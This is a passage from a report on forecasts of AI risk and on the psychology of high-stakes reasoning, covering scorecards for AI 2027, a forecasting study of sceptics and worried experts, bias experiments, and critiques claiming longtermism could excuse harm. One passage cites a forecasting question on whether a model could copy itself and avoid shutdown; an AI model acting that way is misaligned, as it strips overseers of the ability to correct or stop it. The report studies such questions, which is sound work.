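| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | $18 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI in 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |

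Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked unfavorable examples and that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky, who was about 20 when he made the first prediction and has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Defenders add that most people at the time thought human-level AI was centuries away or impossible, and that Yudkowsky was closer to the truth. In 1999, he thought nanotechnology would wipe out humanity unless superintelligent AI prevented it. He was therefore already making confident, dramatic forecasts before he came to fear AI, which looks more like a selection effect than damage done by that fear, although he already believed that extinction was near.

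Garfinkel also discusses a prediction that the rule can't score because it has no date. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", a program that a small team would write with little computing power and that would then rewrite itself and soon transform the world. Hanson was skeptical and thought computing power and data would matter more. AI has since needed vast amounts of both, which favors Hanson, though neither man foresaw the kind of AI that succeeded. Yudkowsky thinks he came out of the debate better than Hanson did.

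Garfinkel's evidence is a good reason not to adopt an estimate just because Yudkowsky holds it. It is weak evidence about believers in general, because Garfinkel chose Yudkowsky for being an outlier. People who worry about AI also differ widely in their forecasts. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a staff member at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gave about a 6% chance to Anthropic's forecast of extremely powerful AI by early 2027.

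*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI automates programming in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and had written an earlier forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that a reader who missed the date on the 2021 forecast could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years.

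*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecasts, estimates how fast each measure moved compared with the *AI 2027* scenario and concludes that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the descriptive predictions, such as unreliable but increasingly useful AI agents, were on schedule. The 65% figure is an average over categories, and averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. The length of coding tasks that AI can handle was growing at 104% of the pace in the team's own model but 66% of the pace in its published graph, because the graph contained an error.

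A critic on the blog Second Thoughts questioned the very low score for how much AI had sped up research. One of the authors replied that the score came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, so the error was in the starting point, not the rate. The team also conceded that AI propaganda had been less effective than it had feared. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The team expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would move the jump to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland both expected full automation of programming later than mid-2028, with median dates of 2029 and the early 2030s. The scenario's record over less than a year is respectable, but it has tended to predict faster progress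 than occurred, and its most important predictions are about 2027.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which in June 2024 predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, has a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong.

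Sceptics are harder to grade individually because many of them make claims without dates. Doctorow, for example, says that today's techniques will never produce intelligence, a prediction that can't be confirmed at any date. In the dated forecasts, the worried individuals in the table mostly overestimated the speed of AI progress, while the sceptical group underestimated it.

### Why careful people still disagree

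In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, to find out why the two sides disagree. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI safety, paid for the study, and its staff helped find the worried participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

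At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. By the end, these estimates were 0.12% and 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4, not because of the discussions. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

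The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. As an example of a useful crux, the institute describes a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives a certain event a 20% chance. If it happens, she raises her estimate to 3.4%, and if not, she lowers it to 0.4%. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would discover that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

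The groups agreed on a surprising amount. Both thought there was around a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at most economically relevant work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would do severe harm, such as extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

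The two sides still differed in their starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and doubted that long chains of theoretical argument help with forecasting. The worried participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and they trusted such chains more. Critics who say that arguments about the far future spoil people's judgement may have this trust in mind. The institute proposes to study whether people who trust long arguments make worse forecasts, but it has not yet tested this. The sceptics also took the risk seriously, and one of them wrote that for their side "a 1% risk is a high risk".

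### What one evening can change

Eight weeks of discussion barely changed the views of people who already knew the subject, but an hour was enough to change those of a lecture audience. The Harvard event in March 2026 presented the case from Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%.

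Kestin and Soares found that the shift depended on how much people already knew.

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change in estimate | Raised it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 points | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points | 22% | 3% |
| Expert (by their own description) | 10 | −4 points | 0% | 20% |

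The groups gave similar estimates before the talk, but afterwards the people less familiar with the subject gave higher ones. Their confidence also rose, by an average of 0.8 on a five-point scale among those who had heard only a little about it. In the whole audience, the share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%.

So the case persuades newcomers, perhaps partly because they had not yet heard the best replies. The experts' slight move in the other direction comes from two people and could be due to chance.

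The survey cannot show whether anyone became more accurate, because the event it asked about has no outcome to compare the answers with. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so if governments do restrain them, no future event will settle whether 50% or 70% was the better answer. The survey could have measured accuracy by asking the same audience, before and after, about things that would happen within a year, such as test scores or new laws, and then checking the answers. The rise in confidence is a reason to run that test, since people who become more confident without becoming more accurate are worse calibrated than before.

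### Does accuracy now tell us who is right about extinction?

Even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about who forecast better. A worried forecaster who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by then gives an 80% chance of avoiding one, and a sceptic who gives 0.12% gives a 99.88% chance of avoiding one. Avoiding catastrophe would therefore shift the odds toward the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.25. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the worried forecaster, but there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts.

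The numbers may also be fragile. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that answers to expert surveys depend on how questions are worded, who chooses to reply and any figures people have just seen. In a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in …") gave a risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected. That is probably right, but an effect a thousand times smaller could still noticeably change an estimate of 3%.

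Researchers hoped that skill on near-term questions would identify the people to trust on distant ones, but so far it hasn't. The tournament found no relation between the two, and *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. A yes would be good evidence that the experts understood the speed of AI progress better. It would be much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on whether advanced AI systems develop dangerous goals and how well societies respond. Few of the questions resolved so far have tested anyone's judgement about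 either.

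## What does psychology show about judgement when the stakes are high?

Forecasting records can't rule out selection effects, but experiments that randomly assign people to high or low stakes can. Psychologists can't put a trillion lives at stake in a laboratory, so they have used money, electric shocks and imagined disasters. Others have surveyed people who already believe that the world is about to end. Those beliefs are closer to the ones this report is about, but the surveys can't rule out selection effects either.

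### A month's income for the right answer

Economists often object that the mistakes psychologists find would disappear if the stakes were high enough. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* (2023) with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some could earn a bonus of 130 shillings (about $1.30) for a correct answer, and others could earn 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income. Sessions were randomly assigned to one bonus or the other, so differences between the two groups can be attributed to the size of the bonus.

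One of the problems was to estimate the chance that a woman who tests positive for breast cancer has it. One percent of women screened at 40 have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 without it, so the chance is 8 out of 103, or about 7.8%. Most people guess far higher because they neglect the base rate, which is how common the disease is among the women screened.

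The students also answered trick questions that have a tempting wrong answer. If a bat and a ball together cost 110 shillings and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 shillings, not 10. In a card puzzle, they chose which cards to turn over to check whether someone had broken a rule.

| Problem | Correct at the smaller bonus | Change at 100 times the bonus | Extra time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
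| Trick questions | 38% | +10 points | 35% |
| Base rates, in percentages | 11% | −3 points | 47% |
| Base rates, in numbers of people | 25% | +8 points | 52% |
| Card puzzle about numbers and colours | 19% | −5 points | 30% |
| Card puzzle about under-age drinking | 59% | +3 points | 28% |

Only the improvement on the trick questions was too large to be explained by chance. The results rule out a gain of more than 3 or 4 points on the two most abstract problems, but a gain of 14 to 18 points remains possible on the others.

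Another test looked at anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. Students generated a number near 20 or near 80 from the digits of their phone number and birth year, then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Their estimates rose by about half a point for every extra point in the irrelevant number, and the bonus made almost no difference to this effect.

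Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students of economics to predict the results. The forecasters expected the huge bonus to improve performance by about 25% over the small one. But an extra minute of thought was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. More effort helps with trick questions, which mainly require people to doubt their first impulse. The other problems require the right way of looking at the question, which effort alone doesn't supply.

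Someone who thinks the fate of humanity depends on her estimate will probably spend longer on it, but the extra time may not remove her errors. The experiment also doesn't support the idea that high stakes corrupt reasoning, since errors were about as common when little was at stake. But the comparison is loose, because the students earned the money for themselves, each question had a correct answer, and the session took about an hour. A person who accepts an astronomical-stakes argument may hold the belief for decades among friends who share it, and nobody can tell her whether she got the answer right.

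### Choking under pressure

In some tasks, a large reward makes people do worse. Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2005), in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, paid 87 residents of a rural town in India to play six games, which included repeating a sequence of coloured lights, throwing balls at a target, and fitting nine metal pieces into a frame. They randomly assigned each player a small, medium or large prize. The large prize, 400 rupees per game, was nearly as much as the average person in rural India spent in a month.

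| Top prize per game | Average share of the possible winnings earned | Games in which players reached the top level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rupees | 35.4% | 25.6% |
| 40 rupees | 36.7% | 22.2% |
| 400 rupees | 19.5% | 6.3% |

A quarter of those playing for the smallest prize fitted all nine pieces into the frame fast enough to reach the top level, but nobody playing for the large prize did. Taken individually, only three of the six games had statistically clear differences.

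In a second experiment, 24 students at MIT found pairs of numbers that added up to ten, and pressed two keys alternately as fast as they could. Raising the top prize from $30 to $300 made them worse at the sums and better at the key-pressing. In a third experiment, 39 students in Chicago solved an average of 1.16 anagrams out of three when working privately, but 0.67 in front of the others. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people under pressure start to monitor skills that work better automatically, or become so absorbed by the reward that they attend less to the task.

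The evidence since then is mixed. Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz (2020), in *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks*, gave 149 people anagrams and sums, much like two of the earlier tasks, and found no significant effect of reward size. With that sample, they could easily have missed a modest effect. A larger experiment did find considerable choking. Professionals may be less vulnerable. *Analysing a built-in advantage in asymmetric darts contests using causal machine learning* (2020) cites two studies in which professional darts players did little or no worse at important moments, perhaps because players who choke rarely become professionals.

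These results apply best to someone who has to perform well within minutes. The Indian players needed a steady hand or a quick memory, while the students in Nairobi had far more time than they used. Choosing a career or estimating p(doom) is much more like the students' task. Choking could matter in an emergency, but it is a poor explanation of how someone reasons about the distant future over several years.

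### Attending to the prize and ignoring the odds

Probability neglect is the tendency to react to how good or bad an outcome would be while barely noticing how likely it is. It would be a serious problem for anyone making an astronomical-stakes argument. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population is 10¹⁴. With that many people, a $100 gift that cuts the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹² saves an expected 100 lives. If the gift cuts the risk by only 10⁻¹⁸, it saves an expected 0.0001 lives, and bednets are a much better choice. A donor who feels the same about both gifts won't notice that the conclusion has reversed.

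The best-known evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favorite movie star and $50. When the prize was certain, 7 of 20 chose the kiss, compared with 14 of 20 when there was only a 1% chance of getting either prize. They proposed that people respond to the mere possibility of an emotional outcome such as a kiss, so lowering its probability reduces its appeal less than it does for money. In another experiment, the median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, but $7 and $10 to avoid the same chances of a painful electric shock.

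The first result did not replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 published studies with thousands of participants each. Among the 7,218 people who answered the question about the kiss, 51% of those certain to get their choice chose the kiss, compared with 47% of those with a 1% chance. This difference was small and in the opposite direction to the original. Psychologists often measure such differences in standard deviations, written as d, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. The d was 0.74 in the original study and −0.08 in the replication.

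The replication did not include the electric shocks, and FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, a page in a database of replications, lists no other attempt. Critics therefore can't cite the kiss experiment as evidence that vivid outcomes make people forget about probability. The shock experiment may still be right, but it tested fear of a brief pain, very different from concern for strangers in the far future. A direct test would ask one group of people who accept astronomical-stakes arguments how much they would give to cut a risk by one in a million, and ask a similar group about one in a billion.

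### Failing to respond to the size of the numbers

Scope neglect is the opposite error, in which people respond to the kind of outcome at stake but barely to its size. Desvousges and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and that the strength of this image determines how much they offer.

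The result is famous partly because it is extreme. The economist Richard Carson reviewed tests of this kind in the 1990s and found that in most of them, people offered more money for more of the good. But the offers often grow far less than the number of birds or lives, which matters when that number grows by a factor of a trillion.

Defenders of longtermism often cite scope neglect. If people feel much the same about 10¹⁰ deaths and 10²⁴, then the common intuition that extinction is only a little worse than a catastrophe with a few survivors may be unreliable. That is a good reason to calculate rather than rely on feelings. But people who calculate have the same feelings as everyone else, so a wrong answer won't feel wrong to them either. Bostrom's ten-billion-fold slip is an example of how little people feel the difference between such numbers.

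People's views about extinction also depend on what they think the future holds. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare a world without a catastrophe, one where a catastrophe kills 80% of humanity, and one where it kills everybody. Most said the larger difference was between the first two, and about a quarter said it was between the last two. When the researchers told another group that humanity would otherwise go on to a long and far better future, about three-quarters said it was between the last two.

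This experiment gave a short version of the astronomical-stakes argument to a randomly chosen group, and it changed what people thought was most important. The result shows that the argument caused the change, but not that it degraded anyone's reasoning. Someone who learns that survival would lead to a wonderful future has learned a relevant fact, so it makes sense for her to think extinction is worse. The experiment doesn't show whether people also become more willing to believe the story about the future because so much depends on it.

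### Does fear raise the estimate?

Critics sometimes suggest that people give a high p(doom) because they are frightened. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, reported that fearful people make pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people make optimistic estimates and take more risks. They found the same pattern in people's temperaments and in emotions induced by the experimenters.

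Lu, Efendic and Feldman, in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the experiments with 780 Americans. They agreed their methods with reviewers before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Fear, anger and happiness had the expected relationship with people's overall optimism and with their estimates for pleasant and ambiguous events, but not with their estimates for unpleasant events or their choices between gambles. *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, Peer Community In's review of the replication, describes it as partially successful.

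The theory's prediction failed for unpleasant events, and the critics need it to hold there because those are the events that matter for p(doom). It also failed for hope, which the theory says should work like fear because both come with a sense of uncertainty. The replication is also correlational, since it measured how fearful people generally were and didn't try to frighten anyone.

In a series of experiments with more than 1,900 participants, Alempaki and colleagues prompted people to think about a positive or a negative experience and then offered them gambles. The prompts had no systematic effect on how much risk people took. The only link between emotion and risk was that people who felt better took more risks. Because the prompts were assigned at random, this is reasonable evidence that a brief reminder of something bad does not make people cautious. It is weaker evidence about the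 effect of spending five years reading about extinction.

A more reliable finding is that people tend to see riskier technologies as less beneficial. In fact, dangerous technologies are often useful, since nobody would put up with the danger otherwise. Efendic (2021), in *Risky therefore not beneficial*, repeated a study from 2000 in two large samples and again found that people who judged a technology riskier judged it much less beneficial, across three technologies. The usual explanation is that people base both judgements on a general feeling of liking or disliking.

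This probably affects both sides of the argument about extinction. Someone who dreads a technology may underestimate its benefits without noticing, and an enthusiast may underestimate its dangers. The enthusiast's error is harder to spot when he also appeals to astronomical stakes, because he likes the technology more for making a vast future possible, and liking it more may make it seem safer to him.

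### People who expect the end of the world

Most of these experiments involve small sums or brief emotions. The social psychologist Matthew Billet, with White and colleagues (2026), studied a belief closer to this report's subject in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 participants, then gave it to 1,409 Americans after registering their hypotheses and methods in advance. The sample included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About one in three thought the world would end in their lifetime.

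Each participant then read about one type of global risk, such as pandemics, nuclear war, economic collapse, environmental disaster or uncontrolled AI. They rated how serious it was and said whether they would support extreme measures against it. Examples of these measures in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) are spending a massive share of the national budget and imposing martial law.

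| Belief about the end of the world | What tended to go with it |
|---|---|
| It is near | Global risks seem more serious; more support for extreme measures |
| Humans will cause it | Global risks seem more serious; more support for extreme measures |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Less support for extreme measures to prevent it |
| "I have some control over it" | More acceptance of dramatic action by governments |
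| It will be a good thing | More tolerance of risk, but also more support for extreme measures |

Billet and colleagues found the last result puzzling, since one might expect people who welcome the end of the world to do nothing. The patterns remained after they controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

People who worry about extinction for secular reasons mostly resemble the first two rows, and often the fourth. They think the danger is close, that humans are creating it and that their own work could change the outcome. On this evidence, we should expect them to support stronger measures than other people do. That isn't in itself degraded reasoning, because someone who thinks there is a real chance that most people will die within twenty years should want to spend more on preventing it. Support for martial law is more troubling,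 because martial law would take away other people's freedom, but the scale combines it with support for spending, so a high score could reflect either.

The study is also correlational, because Billet and colleagues assigned the risks at random but not the beliefs. People who are already alarmed, or who already like forceful government, may find it easier to believe that the end is near. End-of-the-world beliefs also generally decline with age, though not among evangelicals and Muslims, according to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*.

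Another difficulty is that people mean different things by "end of the world". Billet told the broadcaster DW, in *American apocalypse* (2026), that some people mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the destruction of the planet. Some expect paradise to follow. Belief in an afterlife also changes what people think they would lose. PsyPost describes five studies by the psychologist Lifshin, who concluded that belief in an immortal soul makes it easier for people to accept end-of-the-world scenarios. The longtermist argument depends on the good future that extinction would prevent, but a believer who expects the righteous to live happily ever after doesn't think the end of the world would prevent a good future.

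People may not mean what they say in surveys, either. The University of Oxford's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people worldwide thought the end was near, and 8% named that December, when the Mayan calendar was due to reset. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans they never expected to repay. But a person who leaves a well-paid job to work on preventing extinction has shown that she believes the threat is real. Billet's respondents may have been reporting a mood, so a sincerely held belief could have a larger or smaller effect.

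### Does expecting extinction make people give up?

Economic theory suggests that expecting the end could also have the opposite effect. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, examine a mathematical model of how people weigh the present against the future. Suppose there is a chance M each year that humanity dies out. Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself, and whose family stays the same size, gives a benefit t years from now a weight of:

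(1 − M)ᵗ

The weight is the chance that anyone will be there to enjoy the benefit, so she isn't being selfish. If M is 0.1%, she gives a benefit fifty years from now 95% of the weight of the same benefit today. At 1% the weight is 61%, and at 5% it is only 8%. A parent can reduce the effect of her own mortality by having children, who will enjoy what she leaves behind, but this doesn't help if everyone dies at once.

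Growiec and Prettner conclude that the more people acknowledge the risk of extinction, the more impatient they become, and the less they gain by investing to prevent it. This resembles Thorstad's result that a constant high risk makes survival worth less. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion seems to contradict the survey, where people who thought the end was near wanted to do more about it.

The two results can be reconciled. The model concerns people giving up something now for a benefit that arrives decades later, and it assumes that the danger is the same every year. The survey measured support for government measures, which respondents can express without giving anything up. Someone who thinks the danger will peak within ten years, and that money spent now could get humanity past it, would also have reasons to act that a constant risk doesn't give her. Her belief could make her less willing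 to save for retirement and more willing to pay for safety research, and neither would be a mistake. The model contains no data, so we can't use it to estimate how many people behave this way.

### Stories about extinction and present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the common complaint that dramatic talk of extinction distracts the public from problems that AI already causes. In three preregistered online experiments, a total of 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits.

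The headlines about catastrophe raised fear of catastrophe without reducing worry about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms, such as biased systems, than about extinction. Because the study was a large experiment, it is good evidence about the short-term effect of headlines on public concern.

Surveys of what people worry about don't settle whether concern about extinction diverts money from present harms. A respondent can be very worried about both, but a foundation that gives a grant to prevent extinction can't spend the same money on fighting biased hiring software. For someone who accepts that extinction outweighs nearly everything else, moving the money is the intended result. To test whether the money moves, researchers would have to ask people who accept the argument to divide a fixed budget.

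### Moral conviction

Much of the worry about astronomical stakes is that they weaken moral restraint. Psychologists have studied the related question of how people behave when they hold a moral conviction, a strong belief that something is right or wrong whatever the law or custom. In *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, Skitka and Houston (2001) asked people to judge cases in which a murder defendant was either executed after a trial or killed by a vigilante. People who were sure that the defendant was guilty judged the two outcomes about equally fair.

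The result is disturbing, but the participants were told that the defendant was guilty, which made their hypothetical case easier to judge than any real one. The finding is most relevant to people who feel as sure of a coming catastrophe as the participants were of the defendant's guilt. This is one reason overconfidence matters morally as well as mathematically.

In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Every deal asked for a concession on something that many of them held sacred, such as land. Some participants, chosen at random, heard a version that added money or other material benefits. Among those who held the value sacred, this version increased support for violence, while a version in which the other side also gave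 up something sacred reduced it.

People who hold a value sacred refuse to trade it for anything else, while someone who ranks options by expected value will weigh it against other things. An absolutist about extinction would reject any bargain that raised the risk at all. An expected-value reasoner would accept a slightly higher risk for a large enough benefit, just as Bostrom would accept ten million years of delay for one percentage point of safety. Both could come to excuse harm, the absolutist because nothing may stand in the way of a sacred cause, and the expected-value reasoner because the expected benefits outweigh the harm. Research on moral conviction is good evidence about absolutists but much weaker evidence about expected-value reasoners, the people astronomical-stakes arguments are supposed to produce. Also, far more people support violence in surveys than commit it.

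### Who is drawn to these arguments?

Caring equally about everyone and accepting harm for the greater good are both parts of utilitarianism, but in the general public the two attitudes are only weakly related. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018) measured them separately, asking whether people should make large sacrifices to help strangers and whether it can be right to harm an innocent person in order to help more people. People who endorsed making sacrifices for strangers tended to be more empathic, and people who endorsed harming an innocent person tended to score higher on psychopathic traits.

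This finding counts against the idea that anyone who cares about distant strangers will also be ready to hurt people nearby. Syropoulos and colleagues also found that people with longtermist beliefs show more moral concern for both future generations and distant people alive today. Both findings are correlations between survey answers, and people can easily say they care about everybody.

Committed effective altruists are unusual, however, so the public may be a poor guide to them. In *What psychological traits predict interest in effective altruism?*, Caviola and colleagues (2022) identified two relevant traits, a willingness to give up a good deal for people far away and a preference for whatever does the most good, even when it feels cold. The traits were only weakly related in the public, so few people scored high on both, but committed effective altruists usually did. Most effective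 altruists also say in surveys that they lean towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right.

Selection may therefore explain much of what looks odd about this group. A person who already prefers effectiveness to warmth, and already thinks that only outcomes matter, needs little persuading that 10²⁴ future lives outweigh a few present ones. A better study would measure new members' attitudes to harm when they first encounter these arguments and again several years later, and compare them with people who heard the same arguments and rejected them.

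## Does the argument permit harming people now?

On its simplest reading, the argument permits harming people now. Suppose that 10¹⁴ people could live in the future, the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's three figures. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point then has the same expected value as saving a million lives. Someone who ranked acts only by expected lives would therefore kill 999,999 people to achieve that cut. If 10²⁴ people could live, she would do it for a cut of 10⁻¹⁸ in the probability of extinction. If the number of future people had no upper limit, any cut would outweigh any finite number of deaths.

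The five steps of the astronomical-stakes argument don't lead to this conclusion by themselves. They identify the best outcome, but justifying killing to bring it about requires three more assumptions: that causing a death is no worse than failing to prevent one, that the killer can tell the killing will lower the risk, and that no harmless act would work as well.

Some of what critics dislike about the argument comes from its first assumption, that acts should be judged only by their outcomes. Someone who accepted this and counted only the 8 billion people now alive would still kill one person if that cut the risk of extinction by more than one in 8 billion. Counting astronomical numbers of future people makes the problem worse, because it lowers the threshold so far that almost any act might meet it.

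### Three versions of the charge

The harshest version of the charge is in Torres's Current Affairs essay, which claims that longtermism contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe". Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill choosing between two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other very slightly raises the chance that 10¹⁴ people will exist. Torres says their view would require them to flip a coin. This is roughly right about the value of the outcomes, but both buttons help people and neither kills anyone. Torres's conclusion about genocide also assumes that the ends justify the means. Torres cites the scholar Olle Häggström, who worried about what political leaders might excuse if they accepted Bostrom's arithmetic, and adds that Bostrom wanted to keep pre-emptive violence and global surveillance as options.

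Torres concedes that some longtermists have proposed limits on what people may do for the far future. Many people who have never heard of longtermism would support a raid on a laboratory that was about to release a lethal virus. But we should worry about how little evidence a government might demand before ordering such a raid if it believed that 10²⁴ lives were at stake.

A draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper said that when people evaluate actions, they can often "simply ignore" the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years. In *Against Longtermism*, a response to the draft, Vaden Masrani (2020), who co-hosts the podcast Increments, concludes that anyone who believes they aren't adding to existential risk has "carte blanche" to treat others as they please. This doesn't follow, just as an accountant's permission to round off the pennies in a company's accounts isn't permission to steal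 them. Masrani also says that longtermism would excuse neglect forever, since there will always be another thousand years. But Greaves and MacAskill's case depends on facts about the present that could change, such as an unusual chance to affect the future.

His better argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, whose essay "Utopia and Violence" holds that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". Popper thought that people can agree fairly easily on the worst evils around them, such as hunger and disease, because the victims can describe them, but that they can't settle by discussion what an ideal society would be like, so those who insist on building one end up using force. This is a serious objection to coercing people today to fill the galaxy with happy digital minds. It is a weaker objection to preventing extinction, since the death of everyone alive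 is about as concrete an evil as there is, and Popper wanted people to fight epidemics.

Masrani also denies that the expected size of the future can be calculated. He compares possible futures to an infinite row of black and white balls, which can be rearranged to make the share of black balls look like a half, two-thirds or anything else. But the futures that might follow a delivery of bednets are infinite in the same way, and he trusts estimates of what bednets do.

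Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to what they call the techno-utopian approach to studying existential risk, which combines utilitarianism and strong longtermism with transhumanism, the view that it would be valuable for humans to become something beyond human. They don't claim that any longtermist would commit murder. They point out that Bostrom's original definition of existential risk covers any permanent failure to reach advanced technology. By that standard, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe.

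Few people would agree, and in one survey fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists. But researchers who take this approach have gained influence with the United Nations and the British government. Cremer and Kemp therefore worry about "response risk", the danger that measures meant to prevent a catastrophe will do great harm. In the abstract of the 2021 version, they warn that the approach may be especially open to "securitisation", which means treating a problem as an emergency that justifies exceptional powers.

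| Critic | What the charge assumes | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Torres | Future lives outweigh present ones, harming is no worse than failing to help, and someone powerful acts on both beliefs | Limits that powerful people keep to |
| Masrani | People may do anything whose effects are small enough to ignore | Rejecting that assumption |
| Cremer and Kemp | A small group with unusual values influences policy, and fear of catastrophe makes dangerous measures easier to defend | Public control over the measures |

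The hardest charge to answer, and the one that assumes least, is that a frightened government could use a philosopher's numbers to justify an atrocity. The philosopher can reply to Torres by promising never to support one, but that promise would not stop the government.

### Have people killed for the sake of the future before?

Greaves and MacAskill say that a longtermist in the Middle Ages would probably not have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution, and might instead have tried to spread Christianity, "perhaps by violence". They use the example to discuss a different problem, how to decide when you know that you have overlooked something important. They answer that people can still act rationally on the evidence they have. This answer defends the medieval longtermist's reasoning, but only a separate rule against violence would have protected the people he tried to convert.

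The most systematic evidence comes from a 2026 essay by David Althaus and co-authors, *Long Term Risks from Ideological Fanaticism*. It defines ideological fanaticism by three traits, which it says reinforce one another:

- absolute certainty about some supreme truth or authority
- a division of the world into a good "us" and a hated, evil "them"
- a willingness to use any means, including mass violence

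The authors stress that they don't mean fanaticism in the decision-theoretic sense. They counted 116 events since 1800 in which intentional mass violence killed more than 100,000 people. These events killed 266 million people in total, and the ten worst account for 68% of the deaths. They think ideological fanaticism was a major cause of eight of those ten, including the Taiping Rebellion and the mass killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They attribute the other two, the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, mainly to geopolitical rivalry and greed.

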